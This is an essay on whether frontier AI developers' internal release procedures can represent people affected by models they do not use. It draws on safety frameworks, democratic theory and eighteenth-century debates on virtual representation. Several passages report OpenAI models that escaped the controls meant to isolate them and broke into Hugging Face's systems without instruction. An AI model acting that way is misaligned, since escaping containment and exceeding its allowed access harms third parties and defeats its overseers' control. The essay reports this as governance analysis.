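# Who represents people affected by frontier AI releases who do not use the models, and when a developer's own deliberation is enough

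## Release decisions and the people they affect

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Each company makes its own release decisions, which cover whether to make a new model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards, and whether to withdraw it later.

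Releasing a frontier AI model affects the interests of many people who do not use it. These people are affected non-users. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals, for example, its release matters to patients who have never used a chatbot. Many affected non-users live outside the developer's country, and most have no vote, contract or seat on a decision-making body through which they could object.

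### Forms of release, and which ones a developer can undo

A model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Forms of release differ mainly in who holds the file. In a general release, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets anyone with an account send requests. It can also limit this service to selected organisations, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, or withhold the model from everyone outside the company. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. Withdrawal ends access that people already had. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes other options between fully open and fully closed, as well as staged release, in which a developer releases increasingly powerful versions and observes how people use each one before releasing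 the next.

Withholding a model is the easiest release decision to reverse, since the company can still release it the next month. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had paused work on its model Astra because it might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "critical" rating and discussed the stronger safeguards the model would need.

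Access to a model through a company's own servers can also end quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended access after a US export-control directive, and restored it once the government lifted the restrictions. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, point out that the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence for the order.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Weights shared with a limited group can also become public against the developer's wishes. In 2023, Meta gave researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA case by case, and someone leaked them to the public within about a week, according to Seger and colleagues.

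Revoking access to a model does not undo what people have already done with it. Closing a thief's account, for example, does not help the people whose records the thief used the model to steal last week. Withholding a model also gives incomplete protection. Seger and colleagues describe a Google research team that withheld the code for an image-imitation technique because it feared misuse, but one person reproduced the technique in eleven days. A withheld model can also do damage while its developer is testing it, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models.

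### How the companies decide

Each of the three companies has published a safety framework, which contains its own rules on the tests and safeguards required before a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since July 8, and Google DeepMind's framework is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its newer practices, according to its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the 2025 text for details of who decides on deployment.

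The procedure starts with staff testing whether the model can do particular dangerous things, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers unaided. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers before deployment, and staff compile the results in a "Capabilities Report". Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations before the first outside deployment of a new frontier model, though it may skip the full assessment for low-risk cases such as a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months covering all the models it offers to the public, and they add a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

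Then staff compare the results with the framework. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a model that reaches a listed danger level needs safeguards, and someone must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic has loosened its rule. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Instead, it must explain in its Risk Reports whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

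An internal body reviews the case next. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders appointed for one-year terms by the chief executive or the chief executive's delegate. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. It cannot block a release, because the chief executive or delegate makes the final decision and may do so without the group. Anthropic collects comments on the draft report from its staff, and usually from trusted outside experts, and sends everything to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who make the final decision. Google DeepMind requires approval from "the appropriate governance function", without naming it. In its yearly report on AI responsibility, Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind as the body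 that approves model releases. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, describes its governance section as thin, which seems fair because the framework does not identify who decides.

Boards mostly get involved after the release decision is made. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, demand reports and, where necessary, have the board reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

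The Trust is unusual among the bodies in these procedures because its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic but can choose members of its board. Under the Anthropic policy, the trustees receive regular briefings on risk, must approve the choice of outside reviewers, and can request an outside review themselves. The board consults them before it changes the policy. Developers sometimes argue that a release adds little danger because rival models already pose the same danger, which the frameworks call a marginal risk argument. If this argument plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report, which gives the trustees a veto.

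That veto is sensibly placed, because the total danger is what matters to affected non-users, and each developer in a series could truthfully say it added only a little. The other two companies limit the same argument differently. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and finds no meaningful increase in overall risk. Google DeepMind lists the safeguards on other companies' models as one factor among several. It also allows itself to release a model's weights with less than the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, which leaves the one irreversible form of release to the company's judgment.

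None of the three frameworks gives anyone the task of speaking for affected non-users, though the harms they list would presumably fall mostly on those people. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company's later document for regulators includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But employees estimate how likely such harms are and decide what likelihood is acceptable.

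The outsiders who take part are chosen for their technical knowledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic wants reviewers who have experience in testing for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in the company. These reviewers can catch a bad test or a weak argument, which benefits everybody, including non-users, but they have no particular knowledge of what trade-offs a nurse in Lagos would accept. The broadest provision for outside input is in OpenAI's governance document, under which the company "may" seek input from experts "and other stakeholders". The company is not obliged to do so, and the document does not define "stakeholders".

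After the technical advisers submit their findings, only internal deliberation remains, in which a company's staff, leaders and board reason about the release without input from the people affected.

### Kinds of affected non-user

People who are affected by a release but do not use the model vary widely, and whether anyone at the company is likely to think of them depends partly on how the release affects them.

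In the most familiar case, one person's use of a model harms someone who doesn't use it. For example, a person with basic scientific training might use a model to help make a known pathogen, and a commuter who has never heard of the model falls ill. OpenAI bases one of its danger thresholds on this kind of help to novices.

Models also harm people through actions no one told them to take. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems, though no one had instructed them to target the company. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test their full hacking ability. Constantin adds that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, which bears on how far outsiders can rely on insiders' foresight. Yet Domino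 and Weedon note that an internal team had identified an agent from the experiment accessing the internet back in May.

A third kind of non-user is worse off for being left out of a release. OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. Suppose a developer gives a model to large banks and software firms during that window. A rural clinic that runs old, obscure software gets no such help, so its patients are less protected than the banks' customers once attackers have the same abilities. The cautious, restricted release causes this disadvantage, so a developer cannot protect every non-user simply by releasing less.

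A release can also change people's work or surroundings. A translator may lose clients to a model she has never used. A family may have a data centre built near its home to meet demand for the model. These effects can occur without anyone attacking the people affected, and even when the model works as its developer intended.

The last group is people not yet born. Anthropic's thresholds include the possibility that AI systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. People born in 2060 have as much at stake in that as anyone now living, but no survey or hearing can consult them.

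The frameworks cover some of these people much better than others. They concentrate on catastrophes such as large-scale attacks and loss of control over models, and so by extension cover people not yet born. They exclude the translator almost by definition. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if its harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow decline in a trade's income is unlikely to meet the last criterion, however many people it affects. The companies acknowledge other concerns, which Anthropic handles through its usage policy and its research on social effects, but the formal review before a release is designed for catastrophic risks. Domino and Weedon object to treating risk as a technical property of the model because they think it sidelines questions of rights, accountability and remedy. Their criticism applies most strongly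 to the translator and the clinic's patients, and less to the victims of an engineered disease, for whom a technical safeguard may be worth more than any remedy.

### Leaving and complaining

Customers can ordinarily make a company attend to their interests by complaining or by no longer paying. A business that dislikes a new model can switch to a competitor's, and if enough businesses do, the developer will want to know why. A user who gets a dangerous answer can report it through the product. Many of the ways developers learn about problems depend on people using their products. Google, for example, describes asking users for feedback and studying logs of their behavior, along with watching social media and hearing from trusted partners.

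Affected people who do not use a model cannot protect themselves by leaving it. The commuter with the engineered infection has no subscription to cancel, and boycotting the model would not have kept her healthy. She could complain, but this is harder for her than for a user because she does not appear in any log and may never learn that a model played a part, let alone which company's. If she does work it out, she could still be heard, since OpenAI accepts incident reports through external forms and takes note of regulators and the press. But she would be complaining after the harm, as a stranger to the company, and perhaps from a country whose laws the developer did not write its procedures to satisfy. The family by the data centre is better placed because it can at least complain to a local council, while people not yet born are in the worst position of all.

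Commercial incentives also favor customers who want a model sooner, because they bring in revenue and the company hears from them constantly. People who would prefer that the company wait, or that it release the model to their clinic as well, mostly have no dealings with it. Wider access does not correct this. Seger and colleagues distinguish between giving more people the use of AI and giving more people influence over decisions about it. A release that adds a hundred million users may add nothing to the influence of people who still do not use the model.

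That leaves much to the judgment of a few executives, their advisers and their boards. They may be conscientious, and they know far more about the model than the public does. But can they represent people who are affected by the release and have no part in the decision?

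## Who has a claim to be represented

Knowing which outsiders have a claim to representation helps in judging whether a developer's leaders can represent them. The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray trace the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Many people credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should be able to take part in governing.

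Dahl doubted that anyone would find a better general rule of inclusion, but he saw that it had awkward consequences. It might mean giving more votes to people who pay more tax, since tax decisions affect them more, or having one electorate for a city's schools and another for its zoning. A friend in Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that people there ought to vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them, and Dahl could not quite dismiss the idea.

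In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin supports the principle with a simple case. A national fishing quota binds only that country's fishermen, but it affects foreign fishermen too. He thinks electorates based on territory made sense because neighbours tend to affect one another. In a later essay, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he adds that distance has become a poor guide to who affects whom. Frontier models are a good example, since a release by a company in California can change how safe a hospital in Lagos is from hackers.

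### Goodin's regress

Goodin concludes that giving a say to everyone actually affected by a decision is logically incoherent, because the decision itself determines who is affected. Suppose a developer is choosing between offering a new model to a few large banks and offering it to everyone. The first option leaves a rural clinic's patients worse off, and the second harms whoever criminals attack with the model. Nobody can identify the people actually affected until someone has chosen, yet under the principle those people were supposed to make the choice.

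Including everyone whom any of the options might affect, compared with how things stand now, does not settle who has a claim, because someone still has to choose the options. The developer could also have waited a year, published the weights or cancelled the model, and each of these would affect more people. If the affected should also set the agenda, and almost anything could go on it, then almost everyone is possibly affected. Goodin accepts that this means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since no one could run such a system, he suggests international law that compensates affected people instead.

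Goodin also limits what people may vote on. His 2007 article exempts private life and the internal operations of businesses from control by everyone they might affect. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he says more generally that an ideal world need not limit who gets a vote, but should still limit what they vote about.

The regress is a bigger problem when the principle is used to draw up electoral rolls than when it guides a developer on whose interests to think about. A developer can start with the options it is seriously considering, list the groups each would affect, and add others as it learns of them. Even an incomplete list is useful. The developer can also focus on important interests, such as health and safety, which is one of the narrower versions of the principle that Fung and Gray describe. They also mention a modest use for the principle as an early warning that something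 may be wrong when a decision harms the important interests of someone who has no influence over it.

Goodin's point about the agenda still applies to companies. If a developer asks people whether it should release a model in March or in May, it has already decided against anyone who wanted it not to release the model at all.

### A say for people under coercion

One way to stop the principle from extending to everyone is to give a say only to people subjected to coercion. On this view, called the all-subjected principle, governments need to give the people they command some influence over the commands, because they punish those who disobey. A translator who loses clients to a new model would have a claim on the government whose laws she lives under, but not on the model's developer, which has not commanded her to do anything.

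This rule may include more people than its supporters want. Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for offences such as counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so many foreigners would qualify to vote on at least those laws. The rule also leaves out people with an obvious interest. The US directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a command to the company, but customers also lost access to the models.

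The philosopher Laura Valentini doubts that coercion deserves such special treatment. In *Who Should Decide?*, she argues that a threat bends a person's will, but a decision that removes many of a person's options can also restrict their autonomy, sometimes drastically. She adds that coercion does not always create a right to participate. If the police keep an intruder out of her apartment, the intruder has no claim to a vote on who may enter. Both objections seem right, and the first matters more here because frontier developers mostly affect outsiders by changing their circumstances without threatening them.

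### A say in proportion to stakes

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey also tie influence to effects, but they don't assume that everyone included should have an equal share. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), they propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake, meaning how much the options differ in their effect on that person's interests. On this view, equal votes make sense in national elections because citizens have roughly comparable stakes, and people with nothing at stake in a decision get no vote on it.

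Suppose a proposal would benefit 60 people by 1 unit each and harm 40 people by 3 units each. The gains total 60 and the losses 120, so the group loses 60 overall. If everyone has one vote and votes in their own interest, the proposal passes by 60 to 40. If each person's vote is instead weighted by their stake, it fails by 120 to 60.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that can give extra weight to people who are badly off. That person's vote in a choice between x and y has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. Option x wins if the people who do better under x have more total weight than those who do better under y. Each weight is the size of a gain or loss, so x wins exactly when the sum of f(I) over everyone is higher under x. Weighted voting therefore ranks the options by that sum, provided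 people vote according to their interests. It also avoids the cycles that can occur under ordinary majority rule, where one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

The choice of f can reverse a result. Suppose the 60 gainers are very poor and rise from 0 to 1, while the 40 losers are comfortable and fall from 100 to 97. If f is the square root, each gainer's vote has a weight of 1 and each loser's about 0.15, so the proposal that failed by 120 to 60 now passes by 60 to about 6. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this, because they say that nobody can measure stakes without a theory of justice, and they favour one that gives priority to the worst-off.

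It therefore matters a great deal who does the measuring. OpenAI's framework defines severe economic harm in dollars. A weighting in dollars would give a family with few possessions little influence, even if it stood to lose all of them. A developer that set the weights itself could decide most outcomes before anyone voted.

*Democracy and Proportionality* argues that voting is useful even when all the stakes can be measured, because one can often tell how much a person has at stake without knowing which option they prefer. The clinic's patients clearly have a large stake in whether a powerful hacking model becomes widely available, but an outsider could easily be wrong about whether they would want it. Stakes also differ between pairs of options. The translator may care greatly whether a developer releases a model or withholds it, and not at all whether the developer first gives access to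 twenty banks or forty.

Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses a scheme by Goodin and Tanasoca that needs no official measure of stakes. Everyone gets the same total voting power and uses it on whichever decisions they choose. This lets people judge their own stakes, but someone with a great deal at stake in many decisions has to spread the same votes more thinly than someone concerned about only one.

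### Whether a private company owes outsiders anything

Dahl had governments in mind, but Fung and Gray note that most contributors to their book extend the principle to other bodies, including companies. Fung and Gray open with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, and those harmed have no democratic way to influence him. Frontier AI is a fairly close parallel, since a private actor makes a choice with worldwide effects that other people cannot opt out of.

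One argument for obligations to outsiders is based on power. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) concerns automated decision systems, such as those that help courts decide whom to detain before trial. It argues that power over people's careers, healthcare or liberty needs justification whether a government or a company holds it. But the right kind of justification depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome each process would be, so a company doesn't have to hold elections just because a state must.

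A second argument is that a developer owes each person it puts at risk a reason that person could reasonably accept. Suppose a release gives ten million users a small convenience and exposes a million other people to a one-in-a-million chance of death. Even if the total convenience outweighs one expected death, other people's convenience is a poor reason to give those who bear the risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians too, but most pedestrians also benefit from cars, ambulances and delivery vans. A developer could give a similar reason if its model helps to find medicines that non-users will take. It would have to show that those benefits reach the people bearing the risk.

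Critics reply that ordinary businesses affect outsiders all the time without giving them votes. A new supermarket may ruin the village grocer, but few people think the grocer should have had a vote on whether it opened. Valentini borrows a similar example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which rejected suitors may care deeply whom someone marries but have no right to decide.

These cases show that an effect on someone's interests is not enough to give them a right to decide, but they are weaker as a defence of dangerous releases. The suitors had no right to the marriage and the grocer had no right to his customers, whereas someone who dies in an attack that a model made possible had a right not to be killed. The translator's position is much closer to the grocer's, so her claim on the developer is weaker than a potential attack victim's, even if losing her work would change her life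 a great deal.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against calls for wider participation, even where AI does raise questions of justice. He objects that these calls rest on weak grounds and that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, use resources in ways that lead to injustice, and create new problems through the public's moral oversights. He also argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that worry its supporters. He would rather make the officials and agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

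According to Wielinga and Buijsman's *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024), Himmelreich accepts that pervasive effects on people's lives can create a need for democratic legitimation. His first objection is that AI has such effects only as part of an institution that already has the power. Citizens can hold a welfare office that uses an algorithm to account as they would any other welfare office. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that some institutions, such as social media networks, have their influence only because of their algorithms. Frontier developers seem to be institutions of this kind. OpenAI, for example, was the institution responsible for its models when they broke into Hugging Face, and no electorate chooses its leaders.

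The objection about duplication is stronger. Elected governments already regulate AI developers, in California and Europe for example. Their regulators can demand information and impose penalties, which a panel of volunteers cannot, and voters can remove the politicians who appoint the regulators. If regulation is poor, improving it may well do more good than inviting the public into company meetings.

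Better administration in California would do less for people who live elsewhere. A nurse in Lagos, for example, can't influence Californian law the way Californian voters can. Her own government could restrict a model's use in Nigeria, but it couldn't stop criminals in another country from using the model against her hospital. Better administration in California might protect her as a side effect if officials there happened to care about people like her, but she would then depend on their goodwill roughly as she already depends on the company's.

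Himmelreich's worry about resources applies to her too, since Wielinga and Buijsman grant that the most marginalised people often lack the time and money to participate. They add that a company can exploit those who do take part by using their unpaid advice to release a product more smoothly and profitably. They recommend paying participants, and protecting people's interests in another way where effective participation is impossible. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, also concede that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but argue that eight common arguments against it are misconceptions.

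On balance, the critics of giving everyone a vote on every release have the stronger argument. Nobody could organise such votes, and a majority with little at stake could outvote a minority with a great deal at stake. Outsiders can still ask for something much weaker than a vote.

### Being counted, being heard and sharing in the decision

An affected non-user might claim that the developer should count her interests, that it should hear her views, or that she should share in the decision. A company can satisfy any one of these claims without the others, though writers often treat them as the same. An executive could correctly estimate a release's effects on the clinic's patients without speaking to any of them. A company could hold a hearing for the patients and then ignore everything they said. The 40 losers in the voting example each had an equal share in the decision, but that did not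 protect them.

Valentini separates the question of who should make a decision from the question of how they should make it, including which considerations they should weigh. She thinks the all-affected principle answers the second question better than the first. For example, someone choosing a spouse should be sensitive to the feelings of the suitors she turns down, but she doesn't have to give them a vote.

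The claim to be counted has the widest support. The argument from risk leads directly to it, because a developer cannot justify a risk to someone whose losses it did not count. Goodin's regress does little to weaken it, for the reasons given above, and the objection about ordinary businesses does not defeat it when a release endangers people's lives or safety. Valentini does allow exceptions. A university hiring a lecturer should treat the candidates fairly, but it should choose the best one even if another needs the job more, because that is the purpose of hiring. A developer could similarly argue that the purpose of a company is to make money. Anthropic would find this hard to argue, because its policy requires it to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, including those to outsiders.

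Counting people's interests may protect them better than giving them a vote. The philosopher Anna Stilz, whose chapter Fung and Gray summarise, points out that a minority such as the Navajo in the United States may lack the votes to defend its interests, and that people in a global electorate might lack the information to vote well. Arguments about fundamental rights therefore support limits on what a developer may do to people, but only sometimes support giving those people a role in the decision.

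Two different reasons support affected people's claim to be heard. First, they know things about their own lives that a developer does not, so listening to them helps the developer account for their interests correctly. This reason no longer applies if the developer can learn those things another way. The second reason is respect. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that decision-makers should listen to affected people and take them seriously even when doing so doesn't improve the outcome.

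Wielinga and Buijsman support this with research on how people judge procedures. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss and change the division, although 80 percent of the groups left it as it was. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may instead have thought it fairer because they tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm had already chosen well. The experiment also differs from a model release because its participants knew about the decision and could discuss it themselves, while most affected non-users would never learn that a developer had consulted anybody. It therefore lends some support to hearing people who want to speak, but little to the idea that hearing a few of them makes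 the rest feel respected.

A share in the decision needs a stronger argument, and the best candidate appeals to domination. Wielinga and Buijsman take it from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who holds that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no corresponding power. A kind executive who listens still dominates in this sense, because she can stop listening whenever she likes. Young's remedy is therefore to give affected people real power over the decision. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, similarly want affected communities to help set the goals of AI systems and the level of acceptable risk, and they regard consultation without influence as tokenism. They also argue that the public has a claim because it produced the data that developers train their models on. That would cover many people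 who have never used a model, though it seems a better reason for sharing the profits with them than for giving them a say in the release date.

Wider access to a model doesn't give non-users a say in the decision to release it. Seger and colleagues put democratic governance ahead of access because the people affected might prefer restrictions. Spreading the benefits more widely doesn't give non-users a say either. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* argues that the value of democracy lies in a fair and equal procedure for making collective decisions, which people can lack even when the results are good for them. Training a model to respect people's values isn't enough either. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes this kind of alignment from collective control, which also depends on who participates, at which stages, and how their input changes the outcome.

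The argument from domination is a persuasive objection to the present arrangement, but it doesn't settle who should hold the power instead. Himmelreich would prefer a public regulator, which could hold it for the people who elect the government. No such body exists for people abroad, and Valentini would say that a developer cannot wrong them by failing to do the impossible. She makes the same point about US presidential elections. They affect her, as an Italian, more than Brexit did, but including the whole world in them would be impracticable, whereas Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote in its referendum. Similarly, a developer could include a few hundred neighbours of a data centre far more easily than everyone a cyberattack might affect.

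Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule about power rests on a more basic principle, which also covers people who cannot take part: everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to the stakes. Competent people should represent themselves whenever possible, out of respect for their autonomy. Others, such as young children, need a trustee, who should be the person most likely to take correct account of their interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would leave the representation of future generations to the electorate as a whole. They would not choose trustees for their technical expertise, because expertise does not give anyone the right to represent other people or necessarily an understanding of what those people need. A developer's leaders would have to qualify on other grounds, perhaps because they want the same things as the people they affect.

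## Virtual representation: when deciders share the interests of the absent

Eighteenth-century British politicians had a theory, which they called virtual representation, that members of Parliament could represent people who had not elected them as long as they shared those people's interests and feelings. Williams (1996), in *Burkean “Descriptions” and Political Representation*, notes that the theory's usual defenders were Tories, who used it against reformers' complaints that some large cities had no members at all.

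A developer's leaders could make a similar argument today. They use the same hospitals and banks as other people and would die in the same catastrophe, so perhaps everyone else can rely on them to be careful. Whether this argument is good depends on how virtual representation is supposed to protect people, which an American who opposed its use against the colonies explained better than its supporters did.

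### Who else pays

In 1765 Parliament passed the Stamp Act, which taxed legal documents and newspapers in the American colonies. Its supporters accepted that Parliament could tax British subjects only with their consent, given through representatives. They also accepted that the colonists elected no members of Parliament. But most people in Britain had no vote either. The merchants of London and the inhabitants of Leeds, Birmingham and Manchester chose no members, yet the Act's supporters said Parliament still represented them. They concluded that it represented the colonists in the same way.

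The Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany answered them in *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies* (1765). He granted that virtual representation worked inside Britain, because every class that included non-voters also included voters, and usually a few members of Parliament. A tax that ruined London merchants would ruin some who voted and some who sat in the House of Commons. The non-voters' security was that "their oppression will fall also upon the electors and the representatives". They also had friends and relations among the voters, and could become voters themselves by acquiring the required property.

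Colonists had neither protection. However much land a colonist owned, he could vote for Parliament only by moving to Britain and ceasing to be a colonist. And a tax on America might cost English voters nothing. Dulany added that such a tax could even be popular with the English voters who were supposed to protect the colonists, because English taxpayers would not have to pay the money that was taken from colonists.

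Dulany conceded that hurting the colonies would eventually hurt Britain, but he called this connection "a knot too infirm to be relied on". An English voter could only discover it through a long train of reasoning, which few would bother with, while the tax relief was immediate.

Dulany also found a precedent for treating special burdens differently. When Edward III wanted help defending Ireland, he summoned the English lords who owned land there and ordered women with Irish land to send deputies who could consent for them. Under a general tax, the same women would have had to accept what their virtual representatives agreed to. Dulany argued that people can share a common burden without being asked, but should be asked before they are singled out. He quoted Edward I's version of Justinian's maxim about approval by all, and observed that it could hardly mean approval by people who would pay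 none of the tax.

Dulany is more convincing about the colonists than about Britain. A merchant in Manchester might well have bought enough land to vote, but a farm labourer had little prospect of doing so, and Parliament had no labourers who would be harmed by the same laws.

### Interests, feelings and acquaintance

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British House of Commons, gave the theory its best-known definition in 1792, in *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland*. Langrishe sat in the Irish parliament, and Burke was writing to him about whether to let Catholics vote. Catholics made up about two thirds of Ireland's population by Burke's reckoning, but the law gave them no vote. Burke wrote that virtual representation requires "a communion of interests and a sympathy in feelings" between the people making decisions and the people they speak for. Where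 it existed, he often preferred it to election, because he thought voters can choose badly, while common interests and feelings seldom mislead.

But Burke thought virtual representation could not last without "a substratum in the actual", meaning some real votes. A candidate who needed Catholic votes, he argued, would have to keep asking for them and would get to know some Catholics by doing so. Burke was sure that thousands of people in Ireland had never talked to a Catholic except to ask the way or speak to the gardener's workmen. He expected Catholic votes to change the result of hardly any election, but he wanted Catholics to have them anyway because they would give politicians a reason to pay attention.

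Burke wrote that Catholics, without votes, faced candidates who "neither loved, nor respected, nor feared them". As a result, the authorities treated ordinary disorder as a Catholic conspiracy against the state, and some landowners would not rent land to Catholics because tenants who could not vote added nothing to the owners' influence at elections. This was the opposite of virtual representation because it gave unlimited power to "an adverse description", by which Burke meant a hostile group.

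Scholars disagree about how much virtual representation depends on feelings. VoegelinView's *The True Sense of the People* says the political theorist Hanna Pitkin took Burke to be concerned with interests, which exist whatever anyone feels about them. The essay argues that Burke also objected to bigotry against Catholics in itself. That seems the better reading of the letter, in which Burke says that rulers with nothing to gain from harming people may still do so out of pride or jealousy.

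Burke's remarks about acquaintance apply more closely to the staff of frontier developers than any concern about hostility, which there is little reason to suspect. A company that never has to ask a nurse in Lagos for anything can easily go for years without learning what she worries about.

Burke thought even the poorest people could judge "a practical oppression", though not its remedy. That suggests a sensible division of labour for some harms. People in Lagos can tell a developer that criminals are using its model to cheat them, and engineers can work out how to stop it. But Burke underrated what people know about remedies. If an engineer proposed warning bank customers by text message, a customer could point out that the criminals send text messages too.

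### Well-meaning rulers

John Stuart Mill criticized virtual representation on grounds that hold even if the rulers are kind. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wrote that Parliament no longer had any wish to sacrifice working people, who had no direct part in government, and was if anything too generous to them. But he doubted that its members ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a working man". He thought, for example, that almost every leading member was certain that employers were right about strikes and that the strikers' case was absurd, and that anyone who had studied the subject knew better.

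Mill thought the workers' view was sometimes as near the truth as their employers', though he did not think workers were usually right. If the strikers could have replied, he thought, members of Parliament would have had to argue much less superficially. He argued that the interests of excluded people are "always in danger of being overlooked", and that rulers who do consider those interests see them differently from the people concerned.

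From this Mill drew a stronger conclusion, that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for those interests themselves and are in the habit of doing so. His evidence is broad comparisons, such as that of the Greek cities with the provinces of the Persian empire, which differed in many ways besides their form of government. The rule also has exceptions, such as parents, most of whom look after their young children's interests fairly well. But parents live with their children and see at once when something is wrong, which executives in California can't do for the people their models affect abroad.

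The narrower claim about overlooking people is harder to dismiss, and it applies fairly well to developers' safety frameworks. A company may be sincere about testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and spend heavily on it at the expense of profit, but it will still test only for dangers that its own staff and advisers thought of.

### When a group needs its own members

In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) asks when a group needs descriptive representation, meaning representatives who share its members' background and experience. She distinguishes two jobs of an assembly. One is to settle conflicts between known interests, and a representative's background may not matter for this. A right-handed politician who would lose the next election by ignoring left-handers will vote for their interests. The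 other job is to work out what would be good for people, which experience helps with. Left-handers should take part in a discussion of surgical instruments because they are likely to notice things that right-handers miss.

Mansbridge argues that experience is most useful when a group distrusts the people in power or when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that an issue is so new that parties and candidates have not taken positions on it.

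In 1970 Birch Bayh was probably the US senator most sympathetic to the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee for women. He suggested wording modelled on an existing amendment, but the campaigners rejected it as too weak. They also distrusted him, and trusted a young aide who reportedly called them "hysterical" even less. Mansbridge thinks the wording would have removed an uncertainty that later helped to defeat the amendment in the states, and that a powerful female senator might have persuaded the campaigners to accept it. Nobody can know this, but the example is useful because Bayh was on the campaigners' side.

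The other example is from 1993, when a senator amended a bill to renew a design patent that featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator at the time, noticed the amendment and defeated it by persuading enough colleagues to change their votes. Her voters had not instructed her to do this, because the subject had never come up in a campaign.

Mansbridge gives two further reasons for descriptive representation that have less to do with getting decisions right. It can show that members of a group are able to rule where others have denied that they can, and it can make people who have suffered discrimination more willing to accept a government as legitimate. A company is not a government, but people in a former colony might similarly doubt the legitimacy of decisions made for them in San Francisco.

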